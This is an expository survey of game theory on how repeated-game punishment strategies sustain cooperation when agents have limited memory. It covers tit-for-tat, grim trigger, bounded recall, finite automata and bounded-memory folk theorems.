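# Reciprocal punishment among agents with limited memory

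## Repeated games, punishment and the ways agents forget

Reciprocal punishment is one of game theory's main explanations for cooperation among agents who care only about their own payoffs. Each agent cooperates now because the others would punish a defection later. This requires no court, contract or goodwill, but somebody has to remember the defection. Classical theory assumes that every agent remembers every move since the start of the game. Real agents remember less. For example, a firm replaces its managers, a buyer knows a seller only by a rating, or a pricing program stores only the last few prices. Only some threats of punishment still work when memory is limited.

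### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices:

| Own choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. In a single round, two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

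Both players still defect when the game is repeated a known number of times. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Aumann and Sorin (1989) note in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* that this holds for any finite number of rounds. The theory of punishment therefore mostly deals with games that have no known last round.

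Players in such a game compare payoffs at different dates using a discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 3 is worth 3δ today if it arrives next round and 3δ² if it arrives the round after. A player who receives 3 in every round therefore has a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + ... = 3/(1−δ). The discount factor can also reflect the chance that the relationship continues. A perfectly patient player who sees a 10% chance that each round is the last behaves as if δ were 0.9.

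Now suppose both players follow grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects today takes 4 instead of 3. From tomorrow on the other player defects in every round, and the best reply to that is to defect too, for 1 a round. Cooperation holds if

3/(1−δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. The threat deters defection at δ = 0.5, where cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5, but not at δ = 0.2, where cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25.

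The same calculation works for other games. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold as the best one-round payoff minus the agreed payoff, divided by the best one-round payoff minus the punishment payoff. Here that is (4−3)/(4−1). The threshold rises as the temptation grows and falls as the punishment gets harsher.

### Threats worth carrying out

A threat that nobody would carry out should not deter anyone. Nash equilibrium does not rule out such threats, because if a threat deters defection, agents never have to carry it out. Game theorists therefore usually require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating after any history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed the strategies.

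Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma once the discount factor δ reaches 1/3. Both players are willing to carry out the punishment because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the one-round game. After a defection, each expects the other to defect for good, so cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1 and change nothing afterwards. James Friedman used this in the 1970s to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some one-round equilibrium, by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium permanently.

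Players can punish an agent no further than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff they can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is 1, since a player facing a defector can always defect and collect 1. Permanent mutual defection is thus already the harshest punishment available. In many other games the minmax payoff is lower than the payoff in any one-round equilibrium, and harsh punishment is a problem in those games because it can hurt the punisher.

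Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example in which a player can hold the other's payoff to 0 only by accepting −2 itself in every round of the punishment. A player will do this only if it would be punished for refusing. But that second punishment also hurts whoever inflicts it, so it must be backed by a still longer one, and so on. Players who don't discount future payoffs can make the punishment at each level as long as necessary. Discounting prevents this because payoffs in the far future then count for almost nothing. In the example, each further level requires a higher discount factor δ, rising towards 1.

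In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, any deviation leads both players to minmax each other simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed play. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again. The player who deviates gets at most its minmax payoff in that round and delays the return to higher payoffs, so the players don't need to threaten ever longer punishments.

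In the prisoner's dilemma, "minmax each other" means that both players defect. A defector gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow if the punishment lasts one round, so the threat deters defection when δ is at least 1/2. With two rounds of punishment, the threshold is about 0.37. It falls toward grim trigger's 1/3 as the punishment gets longer, so moderately patient players lose nothing by forgiving quickly.

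Fudenberg and Maskin used this construction to prove a folk theorem, a name that goes back to a version game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In words, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax payoffs in equilibrium. For two players the formal statement is:

> Suppose (v₁, v₂) is a feasible payoff pair in which each vᵢ exceeds player i's minmax payoff. Then there is a number δ* < 1 such that, whenever δ* < δ < 1, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player i's average payoff is vᵢ.

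A pair of payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces it. In the theorem, players can coordinate on such mixtures by watching a public random device. A player's average payoff is the discounted total multiplied by 1−δ, so a payoff of 3 in every round averages to 3.

With three or more players, the result also requires the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax point to have as many dimensions as there are players. This makes it possible to reward punishers without also rewarding the culprit. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the result can fail without this condition, using a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives any player an average payoff below 1/4.

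For the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem covers (3, 3). It also covers (3.5, 1.5), which the players reach by cooperating in half the rounds and letting one of them exploit the other in the rest. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. Aumann and Sorin stress that repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the folk theorem shows which outcomes threats could support but is a poor way to predict what players will do.

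The theorem allows players unlimited memory. They may choose a different action after every possible history, and a two-player prisoner's dilemma can generate over a million different histories in ten rounds. Yet the strategies in the two-player proof use very little of this information. To carry out a punishment of fixed length, the players need to know how many rounds have passed since the last deviation and, if the agreed play varies over time, where they are in it.

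### What agents see of each other

An agent cannot remember what it never observed. So far each player has seen the other's actions exactly, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. When agents see only inexact signals of past actions, it matters a good deal whether they all see the same signal (public monitoring) or each sees its own (private monitoring).

Suppose two firms have agreed to keep prices high but might cheat with secret discounts. If both watch one published market price, they can treat a fall in that price as the signal for a price war and start it in the same week. If each sees only its own sales, one firm may have a bad month and start to punish the other, which sees an unprovoked attack because its own sales were fine.

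Randomised play also makes observation less informative, but for a different reason. A pure strategy prescribes a definite action after every history, whereas a mixed strategy chooses some actions at random. Randomising can make punishment harsher. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the matcher wins 1 if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ. The matcher wins every time against an opponent committed to one known side, but an opponent who flips the coin holds the matcher to an average of 0. However, other players see only the resulting action, not the probabilities used to choose it. If two players have agreed to cooperate with probability 0.9, a single defection does not prove that either has broken the agreement.

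Capitaine and colleagues handle this with statistics. Their players keep testing whether the observed actions fit the agreed lottery, and they switch to permanent punishment once the evidence against it is strong enough. Players who rely on such tests sometimes punish the innocent and can take a long time to catch cheats. They also have to remember a whole run of moves, or at least keep a running tally of them, because no single move is enough to show cheating.

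### Four limits on memory

In this literature, "limited memory" refers to at least four different restrictions. They are easy to confuse, and a threat that works under one may fail under another.

Bounded recall restricts an agent to strategies that depend only on the last k rounds, called its window. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) counts it among the two most common models of bounded complexity in repeated games and traces it to work by Robert Aumann in 1981. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which needs a window of only one round because it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

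Aumann and Sorin recount that in the summer of 1978, Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, analyzed a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player could react only to the other's last move. Each player had eight strategies, because a strategy specified whether to cooperate or defect on the first move, after the other cooperated, and after the other defected. They eliminated every strategy that was never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse, then did the same with those that remained. This left both players with tit-for-tat, a result nobody could explain theoretically at the time.

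An agent with bounded recall forgets everything older than its window, however important, but it may still know the round number. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, allow strategies that depend on the round number as well as on recent play, and prove that a folk theorem holds for them. They reserve the term "bounded memory" for agents that don't know the round number. This distinction matters because an agent with no recall can alternate between two actions forever if it knows the round number, but otherwise must repeat the same one.

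The other common model is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends on the current one and the other player's move. Grim trigger needs two states, "nobody has defected" and "somebody has". Such a machine can retain one old fact indefinitely, which a window of recent moves can't do by itself.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) illustrates the gap with a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma with these same payoffs. The strategy punishes a defection in the first round forever, but forgives any later defection as soon as the opponent cooperates again. If one opponent defects in rounds 1 to 100, another cooperates in round 1 and defects in rounds 2 to 100, and both cooperate in round 101, the strategy forgives only the second. A machine with a handful of states can tell these opponents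 apart, but a player who remembers only the last 50 rounds cannot.

Such a machine loses detail, especially counts. A machine with two states cannot distinguish one defection from fifty, and no finite machine can punish every defection with exactly one round if the number of unpunished defections can grow without limit. A large enough machine can run any strategy that depends only on a fixed window of recent rounds, using one state for each possible sequence of moves in the window. But some strategies that run on a finite machine cannot be reproduced with any fixed window, as Ben-Porath's example shows.

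Bounded recall and finite automata limit a single agent's strategy, while finite social memory limits a whole society, because every event eventually becomes invisible to those who act later. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) models this with at most one agent who lives forever and others who live for a limited time and see only what happens while they are alive. Successive managers of a firm are one example.

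A simpler case is a line of agents, each of whom can give its predecessor a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. An agent who gives nothing should get nothing from its own successor, but that successor may not know whether the refusal was selfish or was itself a punishment for something earlier. Even if each agent remembers its own lifetime perfectly, no one remembers what happened before the oldest remaining agent arrived, and gifts between generations tend to collapse in this setting. One agent with a perfect memory cannot make up for this loss. In one of Bhaskar and colleagues' examples, a chain store remembers everything while each new competitor sees only the previous period, and the competitors' behaviour cannot depend on events that only the store remembers.

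In a large population whose members meet at random, the victim of a defection may never see the culprit again, so the culprit's next partners must punish it instead. They see only its record, which contains limited information about its past. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study records that list an agent's own past actions but not those of its partners. If a trader's record lists two defections, a new partner can't tell from it whether the trader cheated two honest partners or punished two known cheats, as it was supposed to.

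The record here can lack the context of an act even when it goes back to the trader's first day. In a later model, presented in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) find that records which can depend on both partners' actions support any action that leaves players strictly above their minmax payoff, while records of only an agent's own actions support fewer.

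All four limits affect punishment because a past defection matters only if the agents who could punish it know about it and act on it. The defection is otherwise payoff-irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't change anyone's options or payoffs today. Strategies differ in what must be remembered, by whom and for how long, for a threat to deter. Under grim trigger, both players must remember forever that somebody once defected. Under tit-for-tat, each player needs to remember only the other's last move, and only for one round, but it is less clear that a victim would want to carry out the punishment.

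## How a punishment fits into a window of past moves

Grim trigger can work with a window of only one round. Suppose two players see every move but react only to the previous round. They cooperate in the first round, and afterwards each cooperates only if both cooperated in the round before. If one of them defects, both defect in the next round. Each round of mutual defection then triggers another, so the punishment continues after the original defection has left the window.

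This version deters defection under the same condition as before, a discount factor δ of at least 1/3. It is also subgame perfect, because cooperating alone during the punishment doesn't end it. The last round still wasn't one of mutual cooperation, so the other player keeps defecting. But the players return to cooperation only if both break the rule in the same round, so a single mistaken defection can leave them defecting indefinitely.

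### Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit-for-tat also needs only one round of memory, and it lets a defector make amends. Two players who use it cooperate in every round. If the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, neither can do better by switching strategies, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection also requires that a player who has just suffered a defection wants to retaliate, and tit-for-tat fails this test at almost every discount factor.

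Suppose player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates. Under tit-for-tat, player 1 defects in the next round, while player 2 copies player 1's last move and cooperates. They swap roles every round after that. Player 1 receives 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, which is worth 4/(1−δ²). If player 1 instead forgives the defection and cooperates, both players cooperate from then on and player 1 gets 3/(1−δ). At δ = 0.5, retaliating is worth about 5.33 and forgiving is worth 6, so player 2 has no reason to take the threat of retaliation seriously.

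Impatient players do want to retaliate, but they also want to defect in the first place. At δ = 0.2, defecting against a tit-for-tat player is worth about 4.17 and cooperating 3.75. To test for subgame perfection, it is enough to ask whether a player gains by departing from the strategy in one round and then returning to it. The answer depends on what happened in the previous round:

| Last round (own move, other's move) | Payoffs from following tit-for-tat | Payoffs after departing once | Following is at least as good if |
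|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, ... | 4, 0, 4, 0, ... | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 4, 0, 4, 0, ... | 3, 3, 3, 3, ... | δ ≤ 1/3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, 4, 0, 4, ... | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 0, 4, 0, 4, ... | δ ≤ 1/3 |

All four conditions hold only at δ = 1/3, where the players are indifferent in every case. A solution exists here because defecting gains exactly 1 whatever the other player does. If the lone defector's payoff were 5 instead of 4, the first two rows would require δ to be exactly 2/3 and the last two exactly 1/4, so tit-for-tat would not be subgame perfect at any discount factor.

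Tit-for-tat treats a punishment as a fresh offence. Each player looks only at the other's last move and ignores its own, so it responds to deserved and undeserved defections in the same way. The window already includes the player's own moves, which it could use to tell the two apart.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players using this strategy both cooperate if their last moves matched and both defect if they differed. After a lone defection, they defect together once and then cooperate again. This punishment, like any other lasting one round in this game, deters defection when δ is at least 1/2.

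The victim is also willing to punish. If it cooperated instead, it would earn 0 rather than 1, and the two moves would differ again, causing another round of mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore subgame perfect at every δ of at least 1/2. It requires more patient players than grim trigger does, but it restores cooperation after one round of punishment.

### Punishing for k rounds

Players with a longer window can punish for longer and still forgive. One such rule is to defect if any of the last k rounds had exactly one defector, and to cooperate otherwise. With k = 1, this is win-stay, lose-shift. A lone defection leads to k rounds of mutual defection. The defector gains 1 at once and then gets 1 instead of 3 in each of those k rounds, so the rule deters defection when 2(δ + δ² + ... + δᵏ) is at least 1.

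| Window | Condition | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 2δ ≥ 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 rounds | 2(δ + δ²) ≥ 1 | about 0.366 |
| 3 rounds | 2(δ + δ² + δ³) ≥ 1 | about 0.343 |
| k grows without limit | 2δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1 | 1/3 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second round of memory, which lowers the threshold by about 0.134. All further rounds together lower it by only about 0.033. Players with δ = 0.4, for example, can sustain cooperation with this rule if they remember two rounds but not if they remember one.

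The window also times the punishment, so players don't have to count rounds. The one-sided defection moves one place back in the window each round, and the punishment ends when that defection drops out. Some institutions similarly delete records after a fixed number of years.

This works only because the rule ignores mutual defection. If mutual defection also counted as an offence, each round of punishment would require another, as under grim trigger. Two players who happen to defect in the same round therefore go unpunished, but neither can bring this about alone. A player who cooperates during the punishment creates a new one-sided defection, which immediately lowers its payoff by 1 and restarts the k rounds. So both players prefer to complete the punishment.

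A longer memory would not help a player exploit the rule. Lin, Tang and colleagues prove that in an infinitely repeated two-player game, any strategy that uses only the last k rounds has a best reply that also uses only the last k rounds.

Mailath and Olszewski show that the same idea works in other two-player games. Patient players can use Fudenberg and Maskin's mutual punishment to sustain any fixed pair of actions that gives both of them more than their minmax payoffs, and they need only a window of fixed length. This works because a lone deviation cannot pass for mutual punishment, since neither player can turn the agreed pair into the mutual punishment by changing only its own action. If player 1 could, player 2 would already be minmaxing it under the agreement, so player 1 couldn't be getting more than its minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone deviation from mutual cooperation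 or mutual defection always produces a one-sided round, so the offence is plain from that round alone.

### Agreements in which players take turns

The folk theorem also covers agreements under which players change their moves from round to round. Suppose two players agree to take turns exploiting each other, so that each alternates between payoffs of 0 and 4 and averages 2. In this game they would do better by always cooperating, but in other games taking turns is the best that players can do. With unlimited memory, the threat of permanent mutual defection sustains the agreement when δ is at least 1/3.

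One-sided rounds are now part of the agreement, so they no longer prove that anyone has broken it. Suppose the players remember one round. After a one-sided round they swap roles, and after any other round both defect. If player 1 cooperates alone while they are punishing a deviation, it gets 0 in that round. But the round looks like player 1's turn to be exploited, so player 2 cooperates in the next round and player 1 gets 4. Player 1 then receives 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on instead of 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which is better for it whenever δ is above 1/3. Any players patient enough to gain from taking turns are therefore also tempted to abandon the punishment.

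*The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2011) shows that a longer window doesn't solve this, using an argument it credits to an anonymous referee. Suppose the players remember 50 rounds, and only the oldest of these violates the agreement. The rule still requires both to defect. But the violation will drop out of the window after this round, so the player whose turn it would be to suffer exploitation can make the latest 50 rounds look perfect by cooperating now, and it prefers to do so.

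The players might accept this and resume taking turns whenever only the oldest round is wrong. But then the same temptation arises one round earlier, when the two oldest rounds are wrong, because a player can bring about the situation that the others will forgive. If they forgive that case too, the temptation moves back another round. Eventually the players would have to resume taking turns after every possible history, which leaves no punishment. Mailath and Olszewski note that the same kind of unravelling underlies a negative result about cooperation between overlapping generations.

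Their remedy is to let the players use a calendar. Every T-th round becomes an announcement round, in which the players' actions show whether the agreement is still in force. In the prisoner's dilemma, they might take turns for ten rounds and then, in the eleventh, both cooperate if nobody has deviated and both defect otherwise. If both defect in the announcement round, they also defect for the next ten rounds and in the next announcement round. A single player cannot end the punishment, because both must cooperate in an announcement round to end it.

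Each player averages 23/11, or about 2.09, under this scheme. Cooperation is hardest to sustain in the announcement round, for the player whose turn it is to be exploited next, who is willing to cooperate if δ is at least about 0.64. The players need a window of 11 rounds and need to know which round is the eleventh. Mailath and Olszewski use such announcements to support, approximately, any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a strict Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. A Nash equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by changing only its own action.

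### Doing without the calendar

Barlo and colleagues object to letting players with limited memory use the round number, because it grows without bound, so a strategy that depends on it still conditions on an unlimited amount of information. They construct equilibria in which players see only a fixed number of recent rounds and don't know the round number.

Without a calendar, players must recognise an announcement from the moves themselves. In the two-player solution for the prisoner's dilemma, the players repeat a cycle that opens with at least two rounds of mutual cooperation, which serve as the announcement. At least one round of mutual defection follows, and then rounds in which only one player cooperates, in whatever proportion the target payoffs require. When the players see the whole opening run followed by the right continuation, they carry on with the cycle and ignore everything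 before it. If either player deviates, both defect until mutual defection fills the window, and then they start a new cycle.

The opening puts a round of mutual defection right after the two rounds of mutual cooperation because neither player alone can turn mutual defection back into mutual cooperation. If the cycle instead went straight from the two rounds of mutual cooperation to a round in which player 1 should defect alone, player 1 could cooperate. The last two rounds would again show mutual cooperation, so the players would think that the signal had just ended, and player 1 could repeat this for as long as it liked. A patient player 1 would do so if the agreement gave it less than 3 on average.

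A single round of mutual cooperation would not be a safe signal either, because player 1 could produce it by cooperating later in the cycle, when it should be the only one to defect. It cannot produce two such rounds in a row, because the players start to punish after the first.

The signal takes up some of the rounds, so the players can only approximate the target payoffs. If the target is 3.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, a cycle of 20 rounds could have ten of mutual cooperation, one of mutual defection and nine in which player 1 exploits player 2, for averages of 3.35 and 1.55. A cycle of 100 rounds, with 50 of mutual cooperation, one of mutual defection and 49 of exploitation, comes closer, with averages of 3.47 and 1.51. Some approximation would be unavoidable even without the signal, because play that depends only on a fixed window of pure actions must eventually repeat.

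Longer cycles also require longer punishments. In the 100-round cycle, player 2 gets a payoff of 0 for 49 rounds in a row. It could defect at the start of this stretch, collect 1 in every round of the punishment and then get the 50 good rounds at the start of a new cycle. Even a player with δ close to 1 would gain from this unless the mutual defection lasted about 145 rounds. In the 20-round cycle, about 25 rounds are enough to deter this.

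For the general proof, Barlo and colleagues use a more conservative window of 2T + K rounds, where K is the length of the cycle and T grows in proportion to K and rises as the target gets closer to the minmax payoffs. For the 100-round cycle, this gives a window of just over 3,000 rounds. That length is sufficient, but a shorter one may also work.

### More players, and the problem of telling them apart

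With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible, because there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone to the minmax payoff. The players then have to single out the culprit and may have to reward the punishers afterwards. The standard construction with n players needs one agreed phase, n punishment phases and n reward phases, or seven phases for three players. The players must be able to tell from the window which phase is under way, how long it has lasted and who has broken the rules.

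Barlo and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Three players each have the actions α, β and γ, and they want to play γ in every round. To punish player 1, players 2 and 3 play α, and player 1's best reply is β. The punishments of players 2 and 3 work the same way. Suppose player 1 plays α instead of β during its own punishment. All three have then played α, which is also what would happen if player 2 or player 3 played α instead of β during its own punishment.

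If this goes on long enough, nothing but α remains in the window, and the players can no longer tell who the culprit is. They still need to agree on what to do then. If they agree to punish player 3, player 1 can escape its own punishment by playing α until α fills the window, since each player minds its own punishment more than anyone else's. If they agree to go back to γ, all three players can escape this way. Making the window longer only delays the escape.

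The confusion cannot arise if the combinations of actions that players use in different phases always differ in at least three players' actions. If two combinations differed in only one player's action, that player could make one phase look like the other. If they differed only in the actions of players 1 and 2, a deviation by player 1 from one combination could produce the same round as a deviation by player 2 from the other, and the remaining players could not tell who had deviated. With at least three differences, players can identify both the phase and the deviator from a round that contains one deviation. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to locate one wrong digit.

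*Repeated games with M-period bounded memory (pure strategies)* (Sabourian, 1998) characterised what subgame-perfect equilibria can achieve when players remember a fixed window of moves, have finitely many actions and don't randomise. Barlo and colleagues explain that this characterisation assumes phases that are distinct in this sense. Sabourian found that the set of equilibria expands very fast, but his players don't discount the future, so we can't use his result to work out how patient players need to be. The distinctness condition is also hard to meet when actions are few. With only two players, two combinations of actions can never differ in three places. With three players and two actions each, at most two combinations are far enough apart, such as "all cooperate" and "all defect", but the players may need seven phases.

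### Storing the past in the actions

Players with a very large choice of actions can avoid the problem. *Repeated games with one-memory* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2009) studies games in which players, such as firms that can set any price, can make small adjustments to their actions. If each player strictly prefers to follow an equilibrium, it will still prefer to do so when the actions change slightly. The players can therefore choose a slightly different action after each history, so that the last round's actions identify everything that came before. A firm might charge 10.001 when nobody has ever deviated, and 10.002 when somebody deviated four rounds ago and the punishment has one round left.

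With this device, one round of memory is enough for the folk theorem to hold when players are patient. Barlo and colleagues also show that, for a fixed discount factor and more than two players, one round approximately supports every payoff that unlimited memory can support with strict incentives. The results for two players also require a common punishment that works whichever player deviated.

The memory here is short only in a formal sense, because a price with unlimited decimal places can encode a history of any length. A firm could not rely on this encoding if its rivals saw prices rounded to the nearest cent. In some games with only a few actions, one round of memory supports no efficient payoffs, even when δ is close to 1. This partly confirms Aumann's 1981 suggestion that limiting memory might reduce the large number of equilibria in repeated games.

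A less extreme version of the device may work if there are three or more players and each has a moderate number of actions. Mailath and Olszewski show that players do not need a calendar when single combinations of actions give the right payoffs for the agreed phase and for each reward phase, and every player takes a different action in each of the 2n + 1 phases. Each player then needs at least 2n + 1 actions, or seven in a three-player game. Players can tell the phase and the culprit from the actions alone, so they need a window only as long as the punishment.

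### Votes and rituals

When actions are few, players can spread the information over several rounds. For games with three or more players, Mailath and Olszewski again rely on a calendar. At fixed intervals the players hold a series of votes, one for each of the 2n + 1 phases, using one ordinary action as "yes" and another as "no". Everybody is supposed to vote "yes" on the current phase and "no" on the others. After the votes, the players know which phase to continue with and can forget the earlier moves that led to it.

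A player might vote dishonestly to avoid a phase it dislikes. If all but one player agree, the others treat the dissenter as a deviator and start punishing it. They make an exception for a player who is already facing punishment, because they have nothing worse to threaten it with. They let it vote however suits it best, but count the votes so that its vote doesn't affect the result.

With only three players, the exception makes some votes ambiguous: two "yes" votes and one "no" can mean that one player has deviated, or that another player is being punished and its vote should be ignored. Mailath and Olszewski have the players return to the agreed play in the ambiguous cases. This still deters a punisher from voting dishonestly, because the punisher would lose the reward that follows the punishment, which it values more than the agreed play.

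With n players, the voting takes 2n + 1 rounds. If they vote once every T rounds, they need to remember T + 2n + 1 rounds. T must be large enough that voting hardly affects average payoffs. If three players' payoffs span 4 units and the proof uses a margin of 0.1, T must exceed 1,120.

Unlike tit-for-tat at δ = 1/3, this equilibrium doesn't depend on indifference. A player who deviates in a way that changes their payoff or the later course of play ends up strictly worse off, even with unlimited memory. Mailath and Olszewski wanted this property because it lets an equilibrium survive when players observe each other with slight errors. Using a calendar doesn't interfere with that purpose, but it weakens the result as an account of players with limited minds.

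Barlo and colleagues obtain a folk theorem for any number of players without the calendar. They assume finitely many actions and, with three or more players, payoffs that can vary independently, as Fudenberg and Maskin do. Each phase begins with its own signal, which they compare to a ritual that players must perform every so often. It consists of two combinations of actions, s and s′, in which every player acts differently. The players perform s′ twice, then s several times, then s′ once more. The number of times they perform s identifies the phase. With three players, the code is as follows:

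| Consecutive rounds of s | What follows |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 or 4 | Punishment of player 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5 | The agreed cycle |
| 6, 7 or 8 | Rewards after the punishment of player 1, 2 or 3 |

Culprits have a reason to interrupt the signal for their own punishment. If the others restarted the signal after each interruption, a culprit who profited from interrupting could do it forever and never be punished. The others therefore continue the signal whatever the culprit does, and they lengthen the punishment by T rounds for each interruption. In a three-player game, the longest signal has seven rounds, so a culprit who interrupts all seven faces a punishment of 8T rounds instead of T.

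This is one reason the window has to be so long. To know when to stop, the punishers must still be able to see the signal and count the interruptions at the end of the longest possible punishment. The bound for n players is T(n+5) + (n+4) + (2n+5) + K rounds, where K is again the length of the cycle. The proof also requires T to be more than twice K, so with three players and a cycle of 100 rounds, the window must cover more than 1,700 rounds.

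The length of the window depends on how closely the players want to approximate their target. The same window works for every target and every discount factor δ above some threshold, so more patient players don't need longer memories. The version published in 2016, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, extends the result to payoffs above the lower minmax level that punishers can enforce by randomising, if players can randomise in every round.

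## Unequal memories and costly memory

The players in these constructions all have equally long memory windows, which cost them nothing. Real agents differ in how much history they keep, and keeping it usually has a cost. Differences in memory change how harshly players can punish each other, and even a tiny memory cost can leave them unable to threaten any punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, unequal memory doesn't affect the minmax payoff, because a player who always defects doesn't have to remember anything. Memory matters when players need to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies.

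### Predicting an opponent with a shorter memory

Most theorems on unequal memory assume that each player picks a deterministic strategy at random before the first round and then follows it. A player who remembers only the last k rounds therefore makes the same move whenever the same k rounds recur.

An opponent with a long enough memory can exploit a player with a short one. In matching pennies, five rounds can go in 4⁵ = 1,024 different ways. If one player remembers five rounds and the other remembers 100,000, then in about 99% of rounds the second player has already seen how the first moved after the same five-round sequence, so it knows the next move and wins.

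The advantage in memory has to be enormous, though. Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player with a window of k rounds can secure nearly its one-round minmax payoff against an opponent with a window of m rounds, provided that m grows more slowly than exponentially in k, so that (log m)/k tends to 0 as the windows grow. Neyman proves this in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* by letting the player draw a random cycle of moves much longer than m. In almost all such cycles, no stretch of k moves occurs twice, so the player can find its place from its own last k moves. The opponent sees only a small part of the cycle at a time and can't tell what comes next.

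Finite automata behave similarly. Ben-Porath found that a machine gains almost no advantage from having the square or cube of its opponent's number of states once both machines are large. Neyman describes how a far larger machine can beat one with n states in matching pennies. The larger machine guesses the opponent's next n moves and the length of the cycle they will lead into. The opponent must return to an earlier state within n rounds, so if both guesses are correct, the larger machine can win every round from then on. Otherwise, it guesses again. Each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(n × 2ⁿ), which is 1 in 10,240 for n = 10, so the machine needs enough states for a huge number of attempts.

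### Coordinating against a victim

Several punishers can also use memory to coordinate. Bavly and Peretz illustrate this with a game that amounts to three players each showing one side of a coin. Player 3, the victim, loses 1 if all three coins match and gets 0 otherwise. If the two punishers flip their coins independently, the victim loses a quarter of the time whichever side it shows, so its minmax payoff is −1/4. If they could secretly flip one coin and both show the result, the victim would lose half the time, so its correlated minmax payoff is −1/2.

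Punishers cannot do this when everyone remembers everything, because the victim has also seen every past move the punishers might use to coordinate. Given those moves, the punishers' next choices are independent of each other.

When the victim has limited memory, the punishers can coordinate on moves that the victim has forgotten. Suppose punisher 1 flips a coin in each of the first 1,000 rounds and then repeats the same sequence forever, while punisher 2 copies the move that punisher 1 made 1,000 rounds earlier. From round 1,001 on, they always show the same side. A victim with a perfect memory would know the sequence by then and show the other side. But a victim who remembers only ten rounds can hardly predict the next move and loses close to 1/2 per round.

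Neyman shows that punishers can reach the correlated minmax payoff, at least approximately, if their windows exceed the victim's by a large enough constant factor. They don't have to randomise, because some fixed sequences are so irregular that a victim with a short window cannot keep track of them, even if it knows the whole sequence when choosing its strategy.

This makes new outcomes possible. In another of Neyman's games, players 1 and 2 can take turns receiving 8 while player 3 gets 4 in every round, so everyone averages 4. With unlimited memory this is not an equilibrium, because player 3 can secure 5 against punishers who choose independently. Punishers who coordinate can limit player 3's payoff to 4, and the arrangement is then approximately an equilibrium if player 1 or player 2 has a far larger machine than player 3.

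Lehrer (1994), in *Finitely Many Players with Bounded Recall in Infinitely Repeated Games*, asked more generally whether differences in information let players coordinate, and how well they can learn each other's patterns while concealing their own. Peretz (2013), in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, found that in some games the minmax payoff falls below its one-round level even when all players have the same memory window, so punishers don't always need longer memories than the victim to hide their coordination from it.

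Bavly and Peretz explain that two punishers who each remember k rounds can settle into a cycle of about 2k rounds that looks like repeated flips of one shared coin. A victim who remembers more than k but fewer than 2k rounds never sees the cycle repeat. The victim can record what it has seen in its own moves, but those moves then earn a lower payoff, and the punishers can read them too.

Peretz also showed that no fixed multiple of the punishers' memory protects the victim in every game. Even if the victim's window is 100 times as long as theirs, in some games the punishers can push the victim's payoff down almost to the correlated minmax. He constructs these games by adding many copies of one of a punisher's actions. The copies have the same payoffs but look different, so the punishers can put more information into each move.

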